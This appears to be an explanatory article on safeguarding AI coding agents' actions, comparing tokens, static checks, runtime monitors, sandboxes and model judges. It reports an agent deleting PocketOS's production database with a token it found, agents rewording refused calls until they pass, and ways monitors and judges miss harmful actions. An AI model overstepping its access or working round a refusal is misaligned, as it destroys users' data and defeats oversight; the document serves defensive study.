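We know the deletion happened because the hosting provider, Railway, later had to recover the data. The agent's reasons are less certain. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

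A check could have stopped the request by denying any command that contained `volumeDelete`, without having to determine which environment the volume belonged to. But somebody would have had to write that rule beforehand. A verdict of "ask" might not have been enough, because the developer would have seen a deletion and a string of letters and digits during a routine task on staging, and might well have approved it.

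A broker would have helped only if PocketOS had also removed the token from the file or revoked it, so that the agent had no usable token to find. But if PocketOS had given the agent a connection to Railway with the same broad token, the broker would have allowed the deletion, because the request was going to Railway and would have passed the destination check.

**A narrower scope** is the most reliable of the three. If the token had not permitted deleting volumes, Railway's server would have refused the request, no matter where the agent had found the token or what the check had missed. A staging-only token would also have worked, as long as staging and production didn't share the volume.

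PocketOS may not have had that choice. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that the founder complained that Railway's deletion request wasn't restricted by environment. PocketOS also hadn't realized that the token allowed this kind of access, according to The Verge, so it had no obvious reason to replace it. The first useful step would have been to list every token and check what it permitted.

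A short token lifetime might have prevented the deletion by accident. The agent found the token in a file, and if it had expired an hour after someone created it, it would probably have been useless by then. If the token had been newly created, the time limit would not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds.

PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the lost data from off-site backups. Railway has since changed its API to prevent similar incidents, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token*. A safeguard on Railway's side can also protect customers who don't know that their tokens are too broad.

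## What can only runtime monitoring see, and what does it cost?

A narrow token limits the damage a call can do, but somebody still has to judge whether a call within the token's scope is safe. Computer scientists have proved that a check can't always determine this before a program runs. In practice, a simpler and more common problem for agents is that some of the facts change or arrive after the check.

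### A question no static check can always answer

Suppose the agent writes this program, and a check has to decide whether it will delete production orders:

```python
look_for_pattern()
delete_orders("production", 90)
```

If `look_for_pattern` deletes nothing itself, the deletion happens only when that function finishes. A check that was always right would therefore have to work out, for every function an agent might write, whether it will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs.

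*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) applies this to security. A static check must accept or reject a program in finite time, before the program runs. It can't enforce "never do X" exactly for every possible program, but it can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the program never does X. For example, if the policy is that a program must eventually finish, a check could simulate each program for 100 steps and accept only those that finish. (Hamlen and colleagues count simulating a program for a limited time as static analysis.) This check would never accept a program that runs forever, but it would reject a harmless one that needs 101 steps.

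For the program above, a check could reject any code that can call `delete_orders`. That would be safe, but it would also block code that only cleans up staging. This kind of overblocking caused some of the false positives in earlier sections.

### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It waits until a forbidden step is about to happen and then stops the program. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember one fact:

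```
file_read = false
before each step:
    if the step sends a message and file_read is true:  stop the program
    if the step reads a file:                           file_read = true
```

Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A violation of such a rule always occurs at a definite step, which the monitor can block. Monitors can't enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen. For example, a monitor can prevent a shop from doing anything else after a customer pays, but it can't make the shop deliver. For the same reason, a check on single calls couldn't catch the agent that never closed its incident ticket.

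A runtime monitor can't directly check whether a program's output reveals a secret, because that depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only the run that happens. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding a program from sending anything after it reads a file.

Hamlen and colleagues also studied a third method, which changes the program before it runs. Suppose a folder contains a secret file, and the policy is that programs must behave exactly as if the file didn't exist. A monitor can't enforce this, because it can't determine how the program would have behaved without the file. Rewriting can enforce it by changing the program so that every listing of the folder leaves the file out. Hiding `.env` from Git, as in the earlier example of the published key, works on the same principle. But Hamlen and colleagues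 prove that some policies can't be enforced by any rewriter.

In this theory, monitors can enforce everything that static checks can, because a monitor could run the static check when the program starts. Hamlen and colleagues warn that this doesn't always make monitors the better choice. A static check doesn't slow the program down, and it finds a problem before the program has done anything, whereas a monitor may find it partway through and have to undo what the program has already done.

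### What the theorems leave open

These results apply to checks that must handle every possible program. A check can be exact if the language is small enough. The call `delete_orders(environment="staging", older_than_days=90)` contains two fixed values and no program to analyse, so a check of the rule "the environment must be staging" is always correct. CaMeL's restricted Python and ShellPlan's restricted Bash also make analysis easier.

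Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons enforcement can fail. The mechanism may lack the computing power to work out the answer, or it may lack the information. The shop's main problem, not knowing which database "staging" refers to, is missing information.

Some of the information doesn't exist yet when the check runs:

- **Computed values.** One example is the value of a shell variable, which ShellPlan checks at execution.
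- **Changing state.** Somebody may edit a setting, a file or a permission after the check.
- **Code fetched later.** A command to install a package can run a script that nobody has downloaded yet.
- **Remote replies.** A server may redirect a request, or a support ticket may contain an unexpected number.

### When "staging" moves

Suppose the shop's check does look up the database behind "staging". It could still go wrong like this:

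```
10:00:00  The check finds that "staging" points to db-7, the rehearsal copy.
          Verdict: allow.
10:00:04  A colleague points "staging" to db-2, the production database.
10:00:06  delete_orders runs, looks up "staging" and deletes customers' orders.
```

A check's verdict can be correct when it is given but wrong by the time the action runs. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem. In the standard example, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name, but an attacker has replaced the file between the two steps. The usual remedy is to open the file once and use that open file for both the check and later operations, so replacing the file under that name has no effect.

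The shop could do the same by having the harness replace "staging" with `db-7` after the lookup. The deletion would then go to `db-7` even if "staging" now pointed to another database. Deleting it would still be a mistake if the colleague had made `db-7` the production database.

Waiting for a person to approve an action makes the gap longer. In a demonstration in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), an agent read a file and asked for permission to overwrite it. While the request was waiting, another session got approval and saved a newer version. When the first agent's approval came through, the software confirmed who was asking, which file was involved and that the permission was still in force. It didn't check whether the file was still the version the agent had read, so the outdated approval let the agent overwrite the newer work.

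Two agents can also cause the problem for each other without any human error. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of the 10 credits in its budget. Two agents each propose a call that costs one credit. If both checks run before either call, both pass because only 9 credits have been spent, and the team ends up spending 11.

### How exposed are agents to this?

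Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of them had a possible timing problem, because one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. This count doesn't show how often anything changes between the two calls.

They tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Their "state integrity monitor" caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences at best, and 14% when the agent wrote its own plans. It compares the sequence of calls with a list of risky pairs, which a model drew up from the tools' descriptions, but despite its name it never checks the state. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about monitors that do. Joining two calls into one tool was the most useful defence, and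 shortened the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Agents that use a web browser have a wider gap, because the page keeps changing while the model processes it. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one case, the user wants a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The agent reads a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 before it acts. All ten agents bought the ticket.

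Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three did better only when something moved on the page, such as when a pop-up covered the button the agent was about to click. Those three identify a button by its place in the page's structure, while most of the others click at a position on the screen. An edit that relies on line numbers goes wrong in much the same way when the lines have moved. But identifying the right button doesn't help if the price next to it has changed.

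Jiang and colleagues then added a re-check to one of the agents. It records changes to the page while the model generates its next action. If it records any, it cancels the action before the agent takes it and notifies the user.

| Protection | Cases in which the agent acted on outdated information |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 |
| A warning in the model's instructions | 14 of 14 |
| Re-check just before the action | 0 of 14 |

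Jiang and colleagues ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. The re-check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of thinking time. They timed the changes on the artificial pages to fall in the gap, so the failure rate in ordinary browsing would be much lower. They acknowledge that the re-check also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, but they didn't evaluate how often this would interrupt a normal task.

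### What does a re-check have to compare?

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested this on 10,302 proposed calls from AgentDojo. After a call passed its check, a program sometimes changed the situation, for instance by revoking a permission or altering the target, which made 4,403 of the calls invalid.

A check at approval time inevitably let all 4,403 through, because the changes came later. Re-checking only the action let 61% through, and re-checking only the permissions and related state let 39% through. Re-checking everything let none through. None of these versions blocked a call that was still valid.

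The perfect score depends on listing the right things to compare. When Shu tried the same mechanism on 2,560 attacks from another team's test suite, 25% still took effect. That suite also tests conditions the mechanism doesn't observe, such as where data came from.

Even a complete re-check leaves a short gap before the action. To close it, the system that carries out the action has to do the comparison as part of the same operation. The shop could store a label inside each database and have the tool send this query:

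```sql
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE age_days > 90
  AND (SELECT label FROM environment) = 'staging'
```

If "staging" now points to production, the label doesn't match and the database deletes nothing. This safeguard takes little work and needs no monitor, but it requires a tool that the shop can change and a label that somebody keeps correct.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only two studies of the timing problem, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues. More have appeared since, but most test the researchers' own remedy on changes the researchers staged. Nobody seems to have measured how often the problem harms real users.

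### Where a monitor or sandbox can stand

A monitor observes different things depending on where it is. Programs ask the operating system to open files and network connections through requests known as *system calls*, and a monitor can inspect these. It can also examine network traffic, or work inside the database. For the shop's deletion, the possibilities look like this:

| Position of the monitor | What it could observe | What it would miss |
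|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Which address the tool connects to and which files it opens | The query, if the connection is encrypted |
| Network, without decryption | The destination and the amount of data | The query |
| Network, with decryption | The whole request, including the token | What the server does with it |
| Database | The query, the number of rows, and any further changes that the deletion sets off | What the developer asked for |

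System calls are a convenient place to monitor a program because it already hands control to the operating system there. Schneider points out that adding a check there creates little overhead, while enforcing a rule that depends on every machine instruction would create a great deal.

A sandbox can block an action without interpreting it. Suppose the shop runs the tool in a sandbox that permits connections only to the address of `db-7`. After the colleague's change, the tool tries to reach `db-2` and the connection fails, although nobody foresaw the change. This works only if the sandbox's rule specifies the address itself. If the rule permits "whatever staging points to", the sandbox will allow the connection to `db-2`.

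Like a narrow token, a sandbox permits everything within its limits, so the agent could still delete all of staging. For files, the sandbox can contain a copy of the project that the user later accepts or discards. Remote services rarely offer an equivalent. Adam and colleagues' small sandboxes inside a tool can fit the limits more closely to the action.

### Can the monitor still stop it?

Databases give a monitor an unusually good opportunity, because they can hold a change provisionally in a *transaction*. The database carries out the change but doesn't make it permanent until the program *commits* it. Until then, the program can *roll back* the transaction, and the data stays as it was. For the shop, this could look as follows:

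```
begin transaction
    delete orders older than 90 days  ->  48,210 rows
    the approval covers 212 rows
roll back
```

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a monitor built on this idea. In the paper's example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a database *trigger* (code that runs automatically after certain changes) adds a notification that nobody approved. The agent's command mentions only the invoice and reports success.

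EffectMatch works in four steps:

1. Before the command runs, the application lists the changes it approves. Here, that is one invoice going from "pending" to "paid".
2. EffectMatch runs the command in an open transaction and records every change to the tables it covers, including changes made by triggers.
3. It compares the recorded changes with the approved ones.
4. If they match, it commits the transaction. Otherwise, it rolls everything back and stops later steps that depend on the result.

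Zhang and colleagues compared EffectMatch with an AgentSpec rule on the same three database tasks. The rule checks a command's text for the kind of change and the table it affects. It rejected all nine commands whose text contained an unapproved change. In another 27 runs, the command itself was fine, but a trigger added a change, removed a row or altered a value. EffectMatch stopped all 27 of these runs, while the rule missed every one. Both let all nine correct runs finish.

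The rule had no way to detect the triggers, so this result illustrates what a check on the text can't detect, but it doesn't show how often triggers surprise anyone in practice. On 206 business tasks, EffectMatch kept all 618 correct runs, but it compared the outcome with a saved copy of the correct result, which a real application wouldn't have. For 12 of those tasks, the team instead worked out the approved changes beforehand from the request, the data and the business rules. EffectMatch again stopped all 117 incorrect outcomes.

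Many actions have no provisional stage. An email or a payment leaves the harness as a request, and a monitor on the user's side can stop it only before it is sent. At PocketOS, for instance, a monitor would have had to block the deletion request itself. Once a request is sent, the monitor can at most find out what happened. If the reply is lost, even that may be impossible, and a second attempt could pay a bill twice. EffectMatch marks such a result as uncertain and doesn't retry.

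In a long task, a monitor may stop an agent only after some steps have already run. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) tested a monitor on 48 workflows in which an agent departed from what the user had authorized. In 38 of them, the monitor blocked the change of plan before the workflow had any protected effect. In five, it required new authorization. In the other five, the agent took steps in the wrong order, and some permitted steps had already run when the monitor stopped the next one. Those steps may be harmless alone, but someone has to decide whether to undo them.

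### What it costs

A runtime monitor often needs access that an offline check does not. To hold a transaction open, EffectMatch has to control either the credential that writes to the database or the point where changes become permanent. It also needs a trusted connection to read the database's configuration. An attacker who took over such a monitor could commit any change that the monitor can. If a monitor checks outgoing requests, putting it in the credential broker at least avoids creating another copy of the credential.

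Monitoring can expose other secrets. A proxy that decrypts traffic receives every password and customer record that passes through it. Jiang and colleagues' monitor records changes to text and form values, which could include a one-time code on a login page. The data these tools record needs the same redaction as the logs discussed earlier.

The delay depends on the design. The browser re-check is too fast for a user to notice. EffectMatch locks the tables it covers until the transaction ends, so other programs must wait to change them. The wait may be acceptable when cleaning up a staging database but not on a busy shop's production database.

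Upkeep is probably the largest burden, and papers rarely measure it. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if somebody has identified every way to send one, including obscure ones. EffectMatch needs a list of the tables, triggers and functions that an action could reach, and refuses to run an action if it finds a route that isn't on the list. This is the right default, but the agent may stop working after a developer adds a trigger. The monitor must also run where the agent can't modify it.

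Blocking an action doesn't finish the task either. Dantas and colleagues describe a system that blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. In a study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. Dantas and colleagues count checks just before each action as runtime monitoring, so neither figure isolates the effect of monitoring without those checks. They give most of their main findings the lowest certainty rating.

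Reviewing the record afterwards avoids the delay and gives the reviewer the most information, because the replies and the final state are known by then. If the review shows that `delete_orders` removed too much, the shop can restore a backup and write a better rule. The review is reliable only if nobody has altered the record, and Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed report any protection against tampering. They also list auditing that respects privacy as an unsolved problem, since a complete record contains everything the agent read, including any private data.

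The table compares the four approaches in their usual forms.

| | Static check | Runtime monitor | Sandbox | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information available** | The action's text, the rules and any saved facts | What happens at the monitored point, such as connections or rows changed | Which files, programs and addresses the action tries to reach | The whole recorded run and its results |
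| **Credential exposure** | None needed if offline, though the text may contain a secret | Often high, from live access or decrypted traffic | Low if the credential stays outside | Secrets may remain in the record |
| **Can it prevent irreversible harm?** | Yes, if the danger shows in the text | Yes, if it acts before the change is permanent or the request leaves | Yes, outside the permitted limits | No, but it can help prevent a repeat |
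| **Delay** | Milliseconds for simple rules | From a fraction of a second to the length of a held transaction | Mostly the time to set it up | None for the action, but perhaps days until somebody reads the record |
| **Typical failure** | "Staging" moves after the check | The harm takes a route that nobody listed | The agent deletes the wrong orders in a database it may use | The reviewer finds the deletion after the backups have expired |

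## What should happen when a check cannot decide?

Suppose the agent proposes `delete_orders(environment="staging", older_than_days=90)`, and the shop's check finds that its saved record of where "staging" points is a week old. No rule forbids the call, but nothing shows that it is safe, and the harness still has to handle it somehow.

| Response | What happens to the deletion | How it tends to go wrong |
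|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The orders stay | The agent gets little done, and users turn the check off |
| Ask a person | The developer gets a prompt | The developer approves out of habit, or isn't there |
| Ask a model judge | A model compares the call with the request | The judge misreads the request, or lacks the same fact as the check |
| Run it in a sandbox | The tool works on a copy | The copy differs from the real database |
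| Return the reason | The agent learns that the record is old | The agent rewords the call until it passes |

A harness can combine these options. Returning the reason takes little effort, and here it could lead the agent to look up the current address and propose the deletion again. Codex and Claude Code both return a reason when their model judges refuse an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that within OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the refusals it received.

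Codex tells the agent not to seek the same outcome by a workaround, to discourage rewording. It also interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the judge reviews the retry again. Claude Code hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if the run is unattended.

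### When the checker itself breaks

A check can also reach no verdict because it has crashed or lost its connection. A system *fails open* if the action then runs, and *fails closed* if it doesn't. Claude Code's hooks fail open on most installations, as described earlier, so a mistyped path can remove a protection without anyone noticing. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to make the check crash.

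Failing closed is safer for the data, but a broken checker can then stop all work. Aident's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found?* describes users whose model provider didn't offer the model that Codex uses as its judge, so Codex blocked every action that needed a review. Aident recommends sending those requests to the user instead, which keeps the sandbox and the approval step. Claude Code similarly starts the session in manual mode if auto mode isn't available, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

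The right choice depends on the action. If the check breaks, the shop could reasonably let the agent keep listing test orders but not deleting them.

### SafeHarness: rules first, then a judge

A *cascade* sends an action to a slower check only when a faster one can't settle it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, use one with three stages:

```
rules give the call a risk score from 0 to 1
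    below 0.3:      allow
    0.7 or above:   block
    in between:     ask the judge
        SAFE:       allow
        UNSAFE:     block
        UNCERTAIN:  ask the judge what caused the call
            the user's intent:    allow
            a prompt injection:   block and restore the last saved state
```

The rules score each call based on the tool's name, its arguments and any file paths. A tool named `drop_database`, for example, scores 0.95. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the call, part of the task and the agent's last five steps. SafeHarness skips the fast approval when something looks suspicious, such as violations in more than 30% of the last 20 actions.

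Lin and colleagues call the last stage *causal diagnostics*. It only prompts the model to assess whether the agent would still make the call without the suspicious text, rather than rerunning the task with that text removed.

Suppose the rules gave `delete_orders` a score of 0.5 and the judge was uncertain. The last stage would decide whether the call came from the user's intent or an injection. The developer asked for a deletion, so the judge would probably answer "the user's intent", and the call would run. But the uncertainty was about where "staging" points, which neither answer settles. Neither answer covers an honest mistake by the agent, and the cascade has no step for asking a person.

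The cascade is one of four layers in SafeHarness. The others filter what the agent reads, limit which tools it may use, and save states to return to after an attack. Lin and colleagues tested the whole system on 200 tasks, each with no attack and with five kinds of attack. Many of the tasks were ones that an agent should refuse. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning:

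| Agent | Protection | Unsafe runs | Runs with a meaningful response | Attacked runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 51.2% | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| | Safety instructions | 40.7% | 94.7% | 55.7% |
| | SafeHarness | 28.7% | 94.3% | 67.5% |
| Agent with a critic | None | 45.0% | 86.5% | 48.1% |
| | Safety instructions | 31.9% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| | SafeHarness | 26.3% | 77.9% | 59.4% |
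| Agent with a lasting memory | None | 62.0% | 95.3% | 33.9% |
| | Safety instructions | 54.2% | 95.3% | 41.9% |
| | SafeHarness | 39.2% | 95.1% | 56.5% |

SafeHarness had the fewest unsafe runs with every agent. But for the agent with a critic (a second model that reviews each action), adding safety instructions to the prompt produced more runs that were both safe and completed under attack than SafeHarness did. Lin and colleagues attribute that agent's lower response rate to blocked unsafe actions. However, a clear refusal should count as a meaningful response, and the rate also fell from 81.5% to 69.5% without an attack.

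Lin and colleagues didn't test SafeHarness with any layer removed, so their results don't show how much the cascade contributed. They argue that each layer is necessary because it protects a different phase of the agent's work. SafeHarness blocked 1,152 actions in 1,200 single-agent runs, but the paper doesn't report how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the runs. If it wrongly classifies some kind of action as safe, it could allow the action when judging and then count the run as safe when grading. Separate rule-based checks on the results reduce this problem but don't remove it.

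### Why most alarms can be false

As with the invalid shell commands earlier, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 20 are harmful. The check catches 95% of the harmful actions and has a false-positive rate of 7%:

```
harmful actions caught:     20 × 0.95     =  19
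harmless actions flagged:   9,980 × 0.07  ≈ 699
total alarms:               19 + 699      ≈ 718
```

Only about one alarm in 38 is real. If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all takes 24 hours of work a day. In the next table, only the false-positive rate changes.

| False-positive rate | Alarms per day | Real alarms | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 718 | 1 in 38 | 24 hours |
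| 1% | 119 | 1 in 6 | 4 hours |
| 0.4% | 59 | 1 in 3 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 29 | 2 in 3 | 1 hour |

Catching all 20 harmful actions instead of 19 would prevent one more accident a day, which could matter a great deal. But it would barely change the reviewer's work, because one alarm in 36 would be real, up from one in 38.

### People who approve by habit

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless actions, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless. In the illustration above, a perfect reviewer who saw every action would approve 99.8% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they seem to pay more attention when there is more to decide.

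An experiment in the August announcement is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

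Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did better. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. The commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the judge than the ambiguous ones that cause many real accidents. Still, the gap is large, and the decline during a session is what one would expect if people stopped reading.

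Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Most of those rules allowed a whole programming language, such as Python, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its protections turned off.

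### How often do model judges err?

Auto mode's judge is itself a cascade. A fast filter passes or flags each action, and only flagged actions get a second, slower review with written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second review reduced this to 0.4%. But the second review also approved some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real overeager actions.

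In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is Auto-review in Codex, which judges only actions that would leave the sandbox. The companies' first published figures were:

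| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of reviewed actions that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

Each company used its own tests, so these figures don't show which judge is better. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% excludes some kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions. With those included, Auto-review missed 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

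Trębacz and colleagues also give an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in three. Three interruptions are far easier to handle than 718 alarms. But the example doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

Later tests of auto mode gave better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. The judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

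Most of that difference seems to come from the agents' models rather than the judges. Without any permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03% with full access, so switching to Auto-review had a larger effect. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an independent test by Machine Heart, reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about running software systems. Many of these actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the judge. The 81% therefore measures the whole system on difficult requests, while Anthropic's 17% comes from incidents in its staff's ordinary work.

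Tests of a judge should include safe actions too, since a judge that refuses everything never misses an attack. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, has 106 scenarios, and in 56 of them the right decision is to let the action proceed.

### Running the command before deciding

A judge that reads only a command's text can lack the information it needs to decide, just as a rule can. The command `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile contains, so it might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, which runs each shell command in a container with no network access before a model judge rules on it. Caper gives the judge a short report of the command's effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise,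 it restores the container and tells the agent why.

For one of their tests, Wu and colleagues hid a harmful action inside a project's own tool in 102 tasks. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same model acted as judge in all three versions below:

| Information given to the judge | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
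| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the judge couldn't tell many dangerous commands from their harmless twins, so it prevented harm mainly by blocking both. Claude Code's auto mode, tested with a different judge model from Anthropic's, blocked only 3.9% of the harmless twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

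Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this test, and ran each task once. No attacker tried to detect the sandbox or delay the harm. Caper covers only effects inside the container. If `delete_orders` ran as a shell command, the report would show that the command tried to reach a database, but not which orders it would have deleted. For the shop's call, looking up the current address would be more useful.

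### Rules or a judge?

People who prefer deterministic checks point out that a rule gives the same verdict every time, so a team can test it, read it after an accident and fix it. A judge's verdict can vary between runs, and attackers can mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI got Auto-review to approve commands it shouldn't have, and they don't expect such systems to ever offer deterministic guarantees.

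Codex's judge can read tool outputs, which helps it work out where a value came from but also exposes it to an attacker's text. Anthropic's judge doesn't see what the agent has read or the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it directly. But it also can't determine whether the agent found a job's name in a search result or invented it.

The reason to use a model judge is that rules can't cover everything a user might mean. A rule can forbid deleting branches, but it can't determine whether "clean up old branches" includes the ones on the shared server. In Li's comparison, the model judge stopped far more attacks than the rule-based gate, though ShellPlan, a stricter deterministic check, allowed none. Rules can also be predictable but bad. For example, auto mode sets aside rules that allow every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the judge.

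Rules work best for actions that are always or never acceptable, and a judge works best for actions whose acceptability depends on what the user asked for. Prompts to a person should be rare enough that the person still reads them, so they are most useful for actions nobody can undo. Anthropic recommends that users personally review important changes to production systems.

For the deletion on staging, the shop's harness could first notify the agent that the address record is out of date. If a fresh lookup shows the staging database, the call can go ahead under the ordinary rules. If it shows production, a rule can block the call without asking anyone. If the lookup fails in the middle of the night, the harness can refuse the call, because deleting old test orders can wait until morning.
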